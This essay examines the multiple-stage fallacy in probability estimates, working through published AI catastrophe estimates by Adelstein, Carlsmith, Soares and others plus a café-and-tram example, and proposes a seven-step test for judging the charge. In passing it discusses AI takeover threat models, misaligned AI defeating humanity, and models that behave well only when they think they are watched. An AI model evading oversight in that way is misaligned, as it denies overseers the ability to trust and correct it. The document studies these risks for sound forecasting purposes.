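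Harms reported several of Adelstein's answers from their correspondence. For example, Adelstein agreed that current models were better described as not very agentic than as "nice", and explained that his 10% chance of never building superintelligence covered the very distant future. These answers clarified the estimate without changing it, and none addressed the double counting.

Adelstein also defended the number on Doom Debates, a podcast about AI risk, in the episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (10 February 2026). P(doom) is slang for the probability of AI catastrophe. He and the host, Liron Shapira, whose own estimate is 50%, spent about seven minutes on the multiple-stage fallacy. Shapira wrote in the episode's description that the chain of probabilities was "potentially" an example of the fallacy and that Adelstein hadn't convinced him. But in a comment under Harms's post, Shapira admitted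 that he had warned Adelstein about the fallacy but "wasn't able to pin down the problem with his stages" as Harms had. Adelstein could hardly be expected to revise his figure in response to such a warning.

### Making "I already conditioned" checkable

An estimator can say "I already conditioned" about any list of stages, just as a critic can say "multiple-stage fallacy." Adelstein was probably sincere, and he had clearly thought about conditioning for the last item. But readers couldn't tell from his statement whether he had done so for the third, and his reasons for that item suggest he mostly hadn't.

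If he had given an unconditional figure beside the 70%, say a 90% chance that better methods work in general, readers could have argued about whether he had learned enough from the failure. He could also have listed his reasons for the first alignment stage and crossed out those that no longer applied at the second.

Saying how the earlier safeguard failed would help even more. Perhaps ordinary training failed because companies were in a hurry, and more careful work might well succeed, say 80% of the time. Or perhaps models learned to behave well only when they thought somebody was watching, so many of the tests on Adelstein's list would fail too, and 20% might be more realistic. If the two explanations are equally likely, the figure should be 50%, and the whole estimate becomes 4.3%.

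Harms's argument also has a gap. He did the hard part, identifying the evidence that Adelstein had used twice, but he never said what the 70% should have been. If he had said 30%, the total would have been 6%, and Adelstein would have had a specific number to accept or dispute.

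## The mirror-image worry: many possible paths can inflate a risk

An estimator can also make an event look too likely by listing many ways it could happen, giving each a modest probability, and adding up the probabilities. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed calling this a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy". As in the original fallacy, small errors in each item add up over a long list, even though every item looks reasonable. Suppose an event can happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 2%. The event's probability is 20%, but an estimator who rates each path at 5% gets 50%.

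The post added that people rarely do this sum. They usually just say that the case for something "is disjunctive", and the reader imagines a large total. MIRI made a remark of this kind in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), writing that the hypothesis that AGI (artificial general intelligence) skilled in science and engineering can quickly outperform people "has a disjunctive character", because many different advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, would each be enough.

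This needn't be a mistake. If one advantage is nearly certain and is enough on its own, the conclusion is nearly certain too. But then the reader should examine that one advantage, and the length of the list hardly matters. If none of the advantages is nearly certain, the total probability depends on how much they overlap, and we can't learn that by calling the case disjunctive.

### Six paths at 10%

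Suppose an event has six possible paths, each correctly estimated to have a 10% chance. If no two can happen together, the event's probability is 60%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If they are one path described in six ways, it is 10%.

A forum article, *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, gives part of the general rule. When any one of several conditions would cause a disaster, the disaster's probability is at least that of the most likely condition and at most the sum of all the conditions' probabilities. Here, that puts the answer between 10% and 60%.

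Most real lists are somewhere in the middle because their paths share a common factor. Suppose all six paths require governments to ignore a warning, and there is a 25% chance that they will. Each path's overall probability is still 10% if it has a 40% chance when governments ignore the warning. If the paths are otherwise independent, the event's probability is 0.25 × (1 − 0.6⁶), or about 24%. Someone who missed the common factor would calculate about 47%.

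So if we assume independence when there is a common factor, we underestimate the probability that every stage in a chain happens and overestimate the probability that at least one of several paths does.

A LessWrong post called *ai x risk approximately ordered by embarassment* ranks AI disasters by how embarrassing it would be to fail to prevent them, with a note that the scenarios are "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive". Their probabilities therefore can't be added up, but a reader who finishes a long list of disasters feeling that one of them is bound to happen has roughly added them up anyway.

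The caution also applies to critics who correct a stepwise estimate by adding other routes to the same outcome. Richard Ngo's three ways for AI progress to get back on schedule, at 5% each, added about 14 percentage points to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4%. That figure is right if the three are independent. But one of them, an international race to build AGI, would itself bring another, a flood of money. If all three nearly always came together, they would add only about 5 points.

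The forecaster who recalled breaking questions into at most four steps thought it wasn't obvious that listing stages is riskier than listing paths. Someone can go just as wrong by reasoning that an event must be very likely because several paths lead to it and none is too improbable.

### Which side gets the "and"

Anyone who makes a stepwise estimate of the probability of catastrophe has also made a many-path argument for safety with the same numbers. This follows from De Morgan's laws, which a commenter used against Harms.

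Middling probabilities therefore distort both kinds of estimate. They push the probability that all n stages happen down towards 1/2ⁿ, and the probability that at least one of n paths happens up towards (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ, which is 63/64 for six paths.

Soares pointed this out in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* because Carlsmith's appendix also included a version of the argument phrased in terms of avoiding catastrophe. Soares wrote that it was no consolation to see a conjunctive 5% turn into a disjunctive 95%. Carlsmith answered that he had included the rephrased version to help show whether a reader's answers depend on the wording, since some people think it is virtuous to be skeptical and give low probabilities to any claim. That is a sensible check, but it can't test whether the argument has the right structure, because both versions have the same structure.

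Soares also gave an example of the conjunctive argument for survival that he wanted Carlsmith to consider. In this argument, humanity makes it to 2070 only if we have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical alignment problem is pretty easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his own numbers and he only wanted to show what such an argument feels like.

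If the outcome depends only on those three conditions, the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. Carlsmith's three-premise version gave 5%. None of the probabilities in either list needs to look extreme, yet the first estimate is more than fifteen times the second.

Someone could even accept both sets of numbers. The chain for catastrophe would then cover about 5% of possible futures and the chain for survival 22.5%, leaving 72.5% in which neither chain is complete. In those futures, at least one of Carlsmith's conditions for catastrophe fails, and so does at least one of the conditions for survival in Soares's example. Most of the difference between the 5% and 77.5% risk estimates arises because Carlsmith's method counts these futures as safe, while the survival chain counts them as catastrophes.

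Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that it depends mainly on the claim that survival needs all three conditions, and that this claim clearly shouldn't be given a probability of 100%. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve a pretty easy problem.

If the three conditions are independent, 45% of futures lack exactly one of them and 32.5% lack two or three. Suppose lacking two or three is always fatal. If lacking one is fatal half the time, the chance of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to 55%, and if lacking one is never fatal, it falls to 32.5%. Carlsmith's reply could therefore more than halve the figure, but getting it near 5% would also require disputing the probabilities or arguing that humanity would often survive with two conditions missing.

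In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter turned Soares's example into an explicit many-path argument that humanity is dead by 2070 if any one of the three conditions fails. The commenter took this seriously but pointed out that justifying it means showing, for each condition, that its failure makes catastrophe highly likely even when the other two hold. For example, having less than 20 years would have to be deadly even if alignment were pretty easy and competent people were working on it. The commenter wasn't 90% confident of that and called the argument for it a "conjunctive case for the disjunctive case for doom".

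The other person answered that 20 years was a red herring, since we might have only two. This is a good answer, because two years could well be too few even for competent people with an easy problem. They also asked whether it wasn't obvious that nobody had come close to solving any of the main parts of alignment. That makes each failure likely, but it doesn't show that any one failure would be enough, which is what the commenter had asked about.

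### A pessimist's chain of 24

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a LessWrong dialogue by Zack M. Davis, turns the charge against the pessimists. Questioned by Simplicia, Doomimir, who expects catastrophe, argues that AI systems that seem aligned while they are weaker than people will want to kill us once they are stronger. He supposes that two dozen things change between those two periods. Even if developers anticipate three-quarters of them, he says, not all their solutions will work on the first try, when a failure would be fatal.

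Simplicia asks whether this is the fallacy Doomimir has derided elsewhere. In her example, multiplying 24 stages at 95% each gives 29%, when the true probability is 90%. Reaching 90% would require about 99.6% per stage, and she thinks the need for such extreme numbers is a clue that the stages aren't independent and that the list was badly chosen.

She offers an analogy. A skeptic could once have argued that nobody would ever build a program that makes pictures people enjoy, because it would have to learn what hands and birds look like, which colors go together, and so on, and nobody could get all of that right at once. But image generators exist. Simplicia asks for a version of Doomimir's argument that doesn't depend on 24 independent dangers. He calls the question stupid, and the dialogue ends with her asking the audience if they know the answer.

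One reader objected to the analogy because nobody got image generation right on the first try. The early image generators were crazy, and developers improved them slowly, which was fine because a bad picture does little harm. The reader contrasted this with superintelligence, self-driving cars and even ordinary business software.

The analogy still seems good for the point about independence. Developers didn't need a separate breakthrough for hands, birds and colors, since the same general method of training on many pictures improved them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the training methods for AI generalize well. If they do, each of Doomimir's 24 problems has a 99.9% chance of coming out right. Otherwise, each has an 80% chance. Each problem then has about a 90% chance overall, and multiplying 24 of those gives 8%. The correct answer is about 49%, almost all of it from the case where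 the methods generalize well. By multiplying the 90% chances, Doomimir would make the same conditioning mistake that critics found in Silver's estimate, but in support of the opposite side.

But the reader's objection makes this less comforting. A 49% chance would be fine for a picture that can be redone, but terrible if there is only one attempt, and the history of image generators doesn't show that AI developers will get more than one.

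The commenter who had joked about the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" also argued that a team that notices and fixes one problem after another becomes less likely to prevent the next one before it happens, whereas a team that has prevented every minor problem gives more reason for hope. So a pessimist and an optimist can both condition on "the developers dealt with the first three problems" and revise their estimates of the risk in opposite directions, depending on how the developers did it.

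Another commenter pointed out a way to survive that Doomimir had left out. People might keep strengthening their defenses, so that an AI that could kill everyone today wouldn't be able to later, and the deadly moment would never arrive. The commenter thought this hope was as flimsy as the hope of solving alignment if development continues at its current speed. Still, it is a separate route, and a chain of problems that must all be solved on the first try doesn't include it.

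### Fifteen things that must go right

Soares had already answered a question like Simplicia's about his own view. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He said people kept telling him that he seemed to expect humanity to hit a narrow target of catastrophe. He believed that survival is the narrow target, because most possible outcomes end in ruin.

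He listed about fifteen things that need to go right, under three headings. First, the state of the world has to allow somebody to use AI to make things good. For example, at least one leading organization needs enough time to build AGI and align it. Second, researchers have to solve the technical problem, which includes seeing every lethal difficulty far enough ahead. Third, the organization that gets there first has to function well internally, which includes telling real solutions from fake ones and not leaking its technology.

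Multiplying fifteen 86% chances gives a 10% chance of survival, so a list like this could produce Soares's figure without much pessimism about any item. But Soares didn't assign probabilities to the items, and he raised the objection himself. He imagined a reader accusing him of "the dual fallacy" after he had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy. He agreed that the items are correlated and that humanity's chance of survival is therefore higher than the product. He wrote that listing more problems can't push his estimate below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He also noted that good enough technical work might make up for a badly run organization, so the items aren't all necessary.

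This is a better reply than "I already conditioned", since Soares names the common factor. But if competence decides nearly all fifteen items together, the list adds little, and his 90% needs a strong case that humanity won't be competent enough. His evidence was mostly the American government's response to COVID-19, when it banned private testing and told people not to use protective equipment, and how little alignment research he thought engaged with the real difficulties. These are reasonable grounds for pessimism, but they don't seem to justify more than 90%.

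A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the post stated what Soares believes without giving many mechanisms or considering many counterarguments, so readers could only judge whether each item on the list sounded plausible. The critic also thought that the parts of the American government likely to handle a threat from AI were more competent than those that handled COVID, citing the government's ability to block exports of chip-making equipment to China.

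Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, gave a partial answer to a similar complaint. He said its main audience was people who already knew MIRI was pessimistic but found it bizarre that Soares saw the risk as disjunctive. The post explains Soares's view well to those readers, but explaining why he sees the risk as disjunctive isn't yet evidence that it is.

Another commenter noticed that Soares had left out a route in which people defeat the rogue AI. He assumed, without stating it as a premise, that if alignment fails, the rogue AI wins. If people defeated the first rogue AIs three times out of ten and then avoided further ones, an estimate of 90% would fall to 63%. Bensinger defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is not very good, since evolution never selected our brains for science and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally in under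 a second. He also cited AlphaGo Zero's three-day mastery of Go. These are reasons to expect AI to think better than we do, but it takes a further argument to show that an early system, perhaps with other AI systems working against it, would defeat everybody.

### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) estimates the risk that AI destroys humanity by considering four "survival stories", any one of which would be enough to save us. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, it might have goals that keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that want to. The estimate covers the next few thousand years, and it counts humanity as "destroyed" if people go extinct, nearly go extinct, or lose the ability to control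 their own lives.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to layers of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, and a disaster happens only if it gets through every layer. So they multiply conditional chances of failure, as Adelstein did. They work through several sets of numbers without committing to one.

| Estimator | Science stalls | Research ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
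|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives every story a probability between 5% and 25%, and report that the probability of destruction is then about 24% to 81%. The lower end should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

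The optimist's and pessimist's probabilities differ by a factor of nine on each story and by a factor of 6,561 on destruction. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%, because avoiding that conclusion takes a lot of confidence. Somebody who sees an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful still has to see a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if it does, to get the risk down to 5%.

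They think that listing ways to survive puts the burden of proof on skeptics of AI risk, who have to say how humanity will survive. That may be good for the debate, but the calculation is still a stepwise estimate of catastrophe, like Carlsmith's, because four things have to fail before destruction happens.

The list also has the opposite weakness. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, pointed out in a commentary in the same journal that if the four stories don't include every way of surviving, the product is too high. His example was a world with many superhuman AI systems, a good number of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. In that world, nobody has stopped AI from growing powerful, the systems needn't have goals that suit us, and people may not be able to disable any of them.

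Dung argued that adding a fifth story called "anything else" makes the list complete only on paper. An estimator can't judge the probability of a category when he has no idea what is in it. Stretching the definition of "oversight" to include these worlds doesn't help either, because what matters is whether he had them in mind when he chose his numbers.

Dung proposed estimating the risk of destruction with both kinds of list. A list of ways to be saved may be incomplete, so it gives an upper bound on the risk. A list of ways to be destroyed, such as Carlsmith's, may also be incomplete, so it gives a lower bound. If someone's lower bound exceeds their upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

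This works as a consistency test, because an estimator who accepted both Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 and the strong optimist's 0.01% for the next few thousand years would contradict himself. But the bounds only protect against omissions. If an estimator assigns too much probability to the four survival stories, the product can still be far below the real risk, even though the list leaves out other ways to survive. So Dung's method doesn't deal with middling probabilities.

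Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle that their figure was an upper bound, and were happy to add worlds with many AI systems as a fifth story, but they doubted that the figure was much too high. Suppose you estimate the chance that a friend comes to your party by listing the reasons he might not: illness, a better party, a babysitter who cancels. You could have missed a reason, but it would be fairly bizarre if he stayed away for one that wasn't on your list.

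The analogy is less reassuring than they suggest, because we know why people skip parties only from seeing it happen many times. Nobody has seen even one civilization survive extremely powerful AI, so we don't know the usual ways it happens. We can still calculate the size of the overestimate if we guess how likely the missing stories are to save us. If a fifth story has a 20% chance of saving us after the other four have failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% becomes 5%. For the figure to fall below 1%, the missing stories together would need a more than 84% chance.

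Another critic, Svarc, kept the list but disputed what Cappelen and colleagues said about one item, alignment. In *Defending Alignment*, he argued that they had given little reason to doubt the alignment story. He noted that countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but that this alone doesn't show that a powerful country would destroy humanity. He also complained that half the examples in the spreadsheet of alignment failures they cited were older than the training method they were meant to discredit. If he persuaded a moderate optimist to raise the probability of the alignment story from 50% to 80%, the chance of destruction would fall from 6.25% to 2.5%, a larger drop than adding a fifth story with a 20% chance would cause.

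### When one failure is enough

Anyone can rewrite a chain of steps to one outcome as a list of paths to the other, so using "and" or "or" isn't evidence of bias, but the two descriptions may not be equally good. A rocket launch needs its engines, valves and seals all to work, and one bad seal can destroy the rocket. Someone who argued that a launch will probably succeed because failure needs a bad seal, a delay in noticing it and a crew that can't respond would have the structure wrong, even with sensible numbers. A person who misses a train, on the other hand, can usually catch another, so a long list of things that could make him late is a poor reason to expect that he will never arrive.

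Soares thinks surviving AI is like the launch, where everything has to work the first time, while Carlsmith thinks there are more chances, as with the trains. Their lists can't settle which of them is right, but some of their other disagreements could. If people can see an AI system go wrong in a small way, withdraw it and try again, then survival doesn't need everything to work the first time, and Soares's list is too long. If almost any system able to do great damage could also kill everyone, as Soares argued about Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, then a single failure may be enough to kill everyone, and humanity does need most of the things on Soares's list.

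## How to tell a legitimate use from an evasive one, step by step

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a particular use of the charge is fair. The seven steps below are a synthesis of what advanced the arguments over Silver, Kaufman, Carlsmith and Adelstein and what stalled them. The control in step 4, the swap in step 5 and the size of the correction in step 6 are proposals without a source.

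All seven steps use the same example. A café owner is considering a lease beside a planned tram line. The lease makes sense only if the line has at least a 25% chance of opening by 2035. She thinks six things have to happen: the city council approves the route, the ministry grants planning permission, the ministry pays its share, the city buys the land, a builder signs at a price the city can afford, and the builder finishes in time. She gives each a 70% chance, and 0.7⁶ is about 12%, so she decides not to sign.

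Her friend objects that this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Her neighbour objects that all six stages depend on whether politicians keep supporting the line. He puts the chance of steady support at 50%, and the chance of each stage at 90% with that support and 50% without it.

### 1. Write the estimate as a chain and ask whether every stage is required

The café owner should ask whether the line could open even if one of her stages failed. She should look hardest at the ministry's money, because the city could borrow instead. Suppose the city would borrow in 20% of the cases where the ministry refuses. The stage then becomes "the city finds the money", with a probability of 76%, and the overall probability rises from 12% to 13%.

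Listing only strictly necessary stages is harder than it sounds. niplav (2024), a blogger who tested the method on a language model, gave the model a worked example about whether his wife would bring home bread. She had to remember (75%), the car had to work (99%), the bakery had to be open (70%) and it had to have bread left (90%), for a total of 47%. niplav had asked for necessary factors, but a working car isn't one, because a person can walk to a bakery. The mistake hardly matters here, since removing a 99% stage barely changes the total.

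This step goes wrong when a critic finds one optional stage and treats the whole estimate as refuted. Deleting a stage only divides the product by that stage's probability. If the café owner crossed the ministry's money off her list, she would get 17%, still well short of one in four. People also tend to look for surplus stages but not missing ones. The café owner forgot that the city has to order trams, and adding that stage would lower her estimate.

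### 2. Ask the critic for a stage, a missing route or a common factor

The neighbour has already answered. The friend can still answer without a complete model of tram politics. He might say that cities very rarely abandon a line once a builder has signed, so the probability of the last stage should be 95%. That would raise the total to 16%, and the café owner could look up how often signed projects finish late.

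A critic who says the stages are correlated has to say what connects them and whether that connection raises or lowers the overall probability. Some connections lower it. For example, if the city pays too much for the land, it has less left for the builder.

A rough figure will do, and the person who doubts an estimate need not be the one who finds the fault. Liron Shapira doubted Adelstein's stages but couldn't say what was wrong with them, and then Max Harms noticed that Adelstein had used the same evidence twice. The best argument against Kaufman's cryonics numbers also came from a commenter, not from Yudkowsky. So the café owner should ask anyone who might know, and shouldn't conclude that her numbers are sound because her friend can't say what is wrong with them.

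### 3. Put the critic's values in and see how far the answer moves

The neighbour agrees that each stage, taken alone, has a 70% chance, since that is the average of 90% and 50%. But the chance that all six happen is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.5⁶, or 27%. Each success makes it more likely that support is steady, so the later stages become easier. (The arithmetic is the same as for averaging two forecasters who disagree about every stage.)

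| Stage | Café owner | Neighbour, if the earlier stages succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Council approves the route | 70% | 70% |
| Ministry grants permission | 70% | 76% |
| Ministry pays its share | 70% | 81% |
| City buys the land | 70% | 84% |
| Builder signs | 70% | 87% |
| Line opens by 2035 | 70% | 88% |
| Product | 12% | 27% |

By the last stage there is a 95% chance that support is steady, which is why the neighbour's figure is so close to 90%.

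His objection more than doubles the estimate and takes it past the café owner's threshold. But it doesn't show that the line will probably open, because his own figures would give only 53% even if support were certain.

The result depends heavily on how much political support matters. Each row below keeps the 50% chance of steady support and an average of 70% per stage.

| Each stage with support | Each stage without it | Chance that the line opens |
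|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 50% | 27% |
| 100% | 40% | 50% |

The café owner's decision depends on how much support matters and how likely it is to be steady. If support matters only a little, as in the second row, she shouldn't sign. She also shouldn't sign if the neighbour is right about how much it matters but the chance of steady support is 40%, because the answer is then 22%. It is therefore more useful for her to read about the next council election than to wonder whether the land purchase deserves 70% or 75%.

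A big change in the answer is not evidence for the critic's values. The neighbour could have said 100% and 40% and reached 50% without doing any more research. To support his figures, he would need something like a list of past projects in which the stages tended to succeed or fail together.

### 4. Run a control

The friend's objection is that someone listed six stages, gave each a middling probability, multiplied, and got a small number. The same is true when we calculate the chance of six heads in six tosses of a fair coin, which is correctly 1 in 64. If the objection were a good reason to reject the café owner's 12%, it would be an equally good reason to reject 1 in 64. LessWrong users call this kind of objection a fully general counterargument.

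The neighbour's objection would be false if he made it about a fair coin, and anyone could show that. The coin has nothing equivalent to political support, and after five heads the sixth toss still has a 50% chance of landing heads.

An objection that never applied to anything would also pass this test, so the control needs a bad estimate as well as a good one, such as multiplying 1/3 a hundred times for the jar of same-coloured jelly beans. The neighbour's kind of objection correctly applies to the jelly bean estimate but not to the coin estimate, while the friend's applies to both.

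The friend may reply that he was talking about guesses, and that nobody has to guess the odds of a coin. That's fair, so he needs a harder control, such as the sales forecasts Kaufman mentioned. Suppose 40% of an online shop's visitors look at an item, 25% of those put it in the basket, and half of those pay. Multiplying these rates gives 5%, which the shop can check against the number of orders. If the friend exempts this too, because the shop measured its rates, he is left claiming that people who guess a chain of probabilities usually guess too low. This is much narrower than his original charge, and it could turn out to be false. Step 6 deals with it.

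### 5. Swap sides

The friend is sure that the city will find the money for the tram. He can think of six possible sources and gives each a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%.

The neighbour's point also applies here. Suppose each source has a 50% chance of paying if political support is steady and a 10% chance if it isn't, which still averages 30%. The chance that at least one pays then falls to 73%, because the sources tend to pay in the same cases, when support is steady. If the friend thinks a common factor is a good objection to the café owner's chain but a quibble about his own list, he is choosing objections by the conclusions they support.

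Some critics in the AI dispute do well on this test. Harms thinks catastrophe is likely, yet his example of careless staging was one that overstated its probability. Soares raised the objection against his own list of fifteen requirements.

The café owner can take the test too. If six things have to go right for her new café to last a year, and she gives each a 70% chance, multiplying them gives 12%. She would reject that figure at once, because a café with good food and a sensible manager will probably get through most of its difficulties, and one without them will probably fail early. She already understands common factors and only has to apply the idea to trams.

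A critic who fails the swap is inconsistent, but the estimate may still be wrong. The friend may be right about her list even if he is careless about his own. The swap also doesn't require anyone to treat all lists alike. Trams can't run if one section of track is missing, so it is right to model building the track as a chain, whatever the critic thinks about funding.

### 6. If the critic names nothing, allow one modest correction

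If the friend still can't name a mistaken stage, a missed route or a common factor, his only remaining objection is that multiplying guessed probabilities tends to give too low an estimate. The size of any correction should depend on how accurate such estimates have been, and there is little evidence on that.

In April 2024 niplav tested the language model GPT-4 on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved after its training data ended. GPT-4 made one set of forecasts by giving a probability directly. It made the other by listing necessary conditions, giving each a conditional probability and multiplying. He compared the two sets by log score, the average logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, where 0 is perfect. The direct forecasts scored −0.439 and the stepwise ones −0.206. If these are natural logarithms, a forecaster who always gave 64%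 or 81% to the outcome that occurred would get the same scores, respectively.

He had been 75% confident that the direct forecasts would do better. He still suspects that multiplying pushes answers towards zero, but now thinks the extra thought involved makes up for it.

The test has weaknesses. The direct-forecast prompt told GPT-4 to write only the probability, so only the stepwise version had room to reason. niplav thought it slightly more likely than not that telling the model to think step by step would do better than multiplying. A method that tends to give low probabilities will also score well on any set of questions where most of the events don't happen. And a language model from 2023 may not make the same mistakes as people.

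Research on people mostly concerns estimates of quantities, not probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two published studies in which people either estimated a number directly or estimated its parts and multiplied them. Multiplying improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six problems without such answers. If this held for probabilities, it might support multiplying for unlikely events, where critics object to it most. But estimating a large number is quite different from estimating the chance of a chain of events.

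*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a short survey of this research on the Effective Altruism Forum, got its title after a reader pointed out that the evidence against the method looked as weak as the evidence for it. The survey proposed that four forecasters make 70 forecasts between them, some by stages and some directly, which would take less than six hours. That would probably be too few forecasts to settle whether the method helps, but they would be a start.

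So the café owner has some reason, mostly from theory and a few famous cases, to expect that multiplying a chain of guessed probabilities gives too low an estimate, but little reason to think it is low by much. Suppose she gives a one in four chance that estimates like hers are too low by a factor of three on average, and a three in four chance that they are about right. The correction is then a factor of 1.5, which raises her estimate from 12% to 18%. The one in four is a guess, and someone more suspicious could say one in two and double the original 12%, but a larger correction would be hard to justify on this evidence.

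She should make this correction only once. If three more friends say "multiple-stage fallacy", they have given her no new evidence. She also shouldn't apply it to the neighbour's 27%, which already accounts for a common factor. That factor is one of the main reasons to expect a guessed chain to be too low, so she would be correcting the same mistake twice. And she shouldn't make the correction at all when somebody has measured the stages, as the online shop did.

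The two objections therefore lead to different decisions. The neighbour's raises her estimate above one in four if his values are right, and the friend's doesn't.

### 7. Ask what the estimator owes in return

If critics must do all this, estimators should do more than report the product of their stages. An estimator can help most by writing down a direct guess at the overall probability before listing the stages. If the café owner first guessed 30% for the tram and her stages gave 12%, she should work out which number she believes. Writing the guess afterwards is much less useful, because she may unconsciously choose a number that agrees with the product.

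Forecasters have tried a version of this. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, describes how the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters, people with unusually good records in its tournaments, review his report. In the survey, they were told about the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether multiplying their probabilities gave a much higher or lower answer than estimating the whole directly. The group's medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%, while its overall estimate was 1%.

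A gap that large looks like a result of the fallacy, but some of it could come from multiplying medians. Suppose three forecasters judge two stages. One says 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the last 20% and 20%. The median for each stage is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%. To know whether multiplying lowered the superforecasters' answers, we would have to compare each person's product with their own direct estimate.

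The survey also shows why it helps to ask about a single stage in two ways. The group gave an 80% chance that people could build APS systems by 2070, and a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith noted that the answers don't contradict each other, because the terms are defined differently, but he wasn't sure the definitions justified so large a gap.

If there is a record of similar cases, it is better than a direct guess. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by working through the sequences of failures that could lead to one. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) write that this method has defects, notably in giving an absolute figure for the overall risk, and is best complemented with statistics from experience. If eight of the last 40 comparable tram plans led to a working line by their target date, the café owner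 has a figure of 20% that doesn't depend on her stages. Forty cases are too few to choose firmly between 12% and 27%, but they would make both 2% and 60% implausible.

With fewer stages, caution has fewer chances to add up, although merging two stages changes nothing if the estimator just multiplies their old probabilities together. The café owner should also choose stages she knows something about. She may know roughly how often the ministry pays for tram lines but nothing about how the city buys land. According to a review of forecasting research that niplav quotes, splitting a question can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many that people get tired.

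Common factors belong in the list, as Carlsmith recommended. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* notes that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors, and six guesses made in the same pessimistic mood probably have them. If the café owner makes "political support stays steady" her first item, she needs only three numbers: the chance of steady support, the chance that the line opens with that support, and the chance that it opens without it. On the neighbour's figures these are 50%, 53% and 1.6%. They are also easier to check than her original six. If 53% seems too low for a line with steady political support, she can raise it to 70%, and the total becomes 36%.

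She should also include a leftover term for routes she hasn't thought of, such as a neighbouring city extending its own line past her door. If such routes rescue the project in 3% of the cases where her chain breaks, they add about two percentage points to her estimate. Leftover terms can grow too large. Kaufman found that his "other" entries cut his estimate to a quarter of what it would have been, so it helps to compare the size of the leftover with the things she could name.

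Lastly, she should put an unconditional figure beside each conditional one, as Adelstein could have done.

### Signs of evasion

None of these signs proves bad faith, and an honest person in a hurry will show some of them. The critic may be avoiding the argument if he:

- never gives a number of his own, even a rough one, so nobody can tell how much he disagrees;
- moves to a different mistake each time the estimator answers, from conditioning to missing routes to middling probabilities, and never withdraws any of them;
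- attacks an early version of the estimate after the estimator has corrected it;
- fixes one stage and then argues as if the event were likely, when the correction took it from 2% to 4%;
- explains the low number by the estimator's wish for a low number.

An estimator may be doing the same if she:

- adds stages after somebody has persuaded her to raise one;
- says she conditioned but can't say what any figure would have been otherwise;
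- gives every stage the same number, as the café owner did;
- accepts a higher figure at one stage and quietly lowers another, so that the total stays where it was;
- says that a suggested route was "already included" in a stage whose definition doesn't mention it.

Adding stages is the easiest to check. Suppose the café owner splits the builder's signature into three parts: a builder makes an offer, the offer fits the budget, and the lawyers finish the contract. Splitting a stage doesn't change the event, so the probabilities of the three parts should still multiply to 70%, or about 89% each if they are equally likely. If she gives each part 70% instead, her total for the tram drops from 12% to under 6%.

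Estimators, in turn, often accuse anyone with a higher number of committing the conjunction fallacy and being taken in by a detailed story. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky says he used to call the multiple-stage fallacy the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people say they are avoiding the conjunction fallacy when they multiply their way to a tiny number. Arbital adds that such estimates may sound more persuasive to readers who have read about the conjunction fallacy. This accusation should be treated the same way as the friend's, so the café owner would have to say which part of the neighbour's story is less likely than the neighbour thinks.

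### Where the steps fail

A critic can have good reason to doubt an estimate without being able to identify which stage is wrong. The error may be spread thinly over all six stages, or the critic may know the right overall probability without knowing the probability of each stage. Bettors in March 2016 thought Trump was far more likely to clear Silver's last two stages than Silver had, but their prices didn't show the probability of either stage alone. Yudkowsky guessed 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for the convention, while Arbital reverses the two figures. A critic could therefore know that Silver's combined probability for the two stages was too low without knowing which of his 50% figures was further off.

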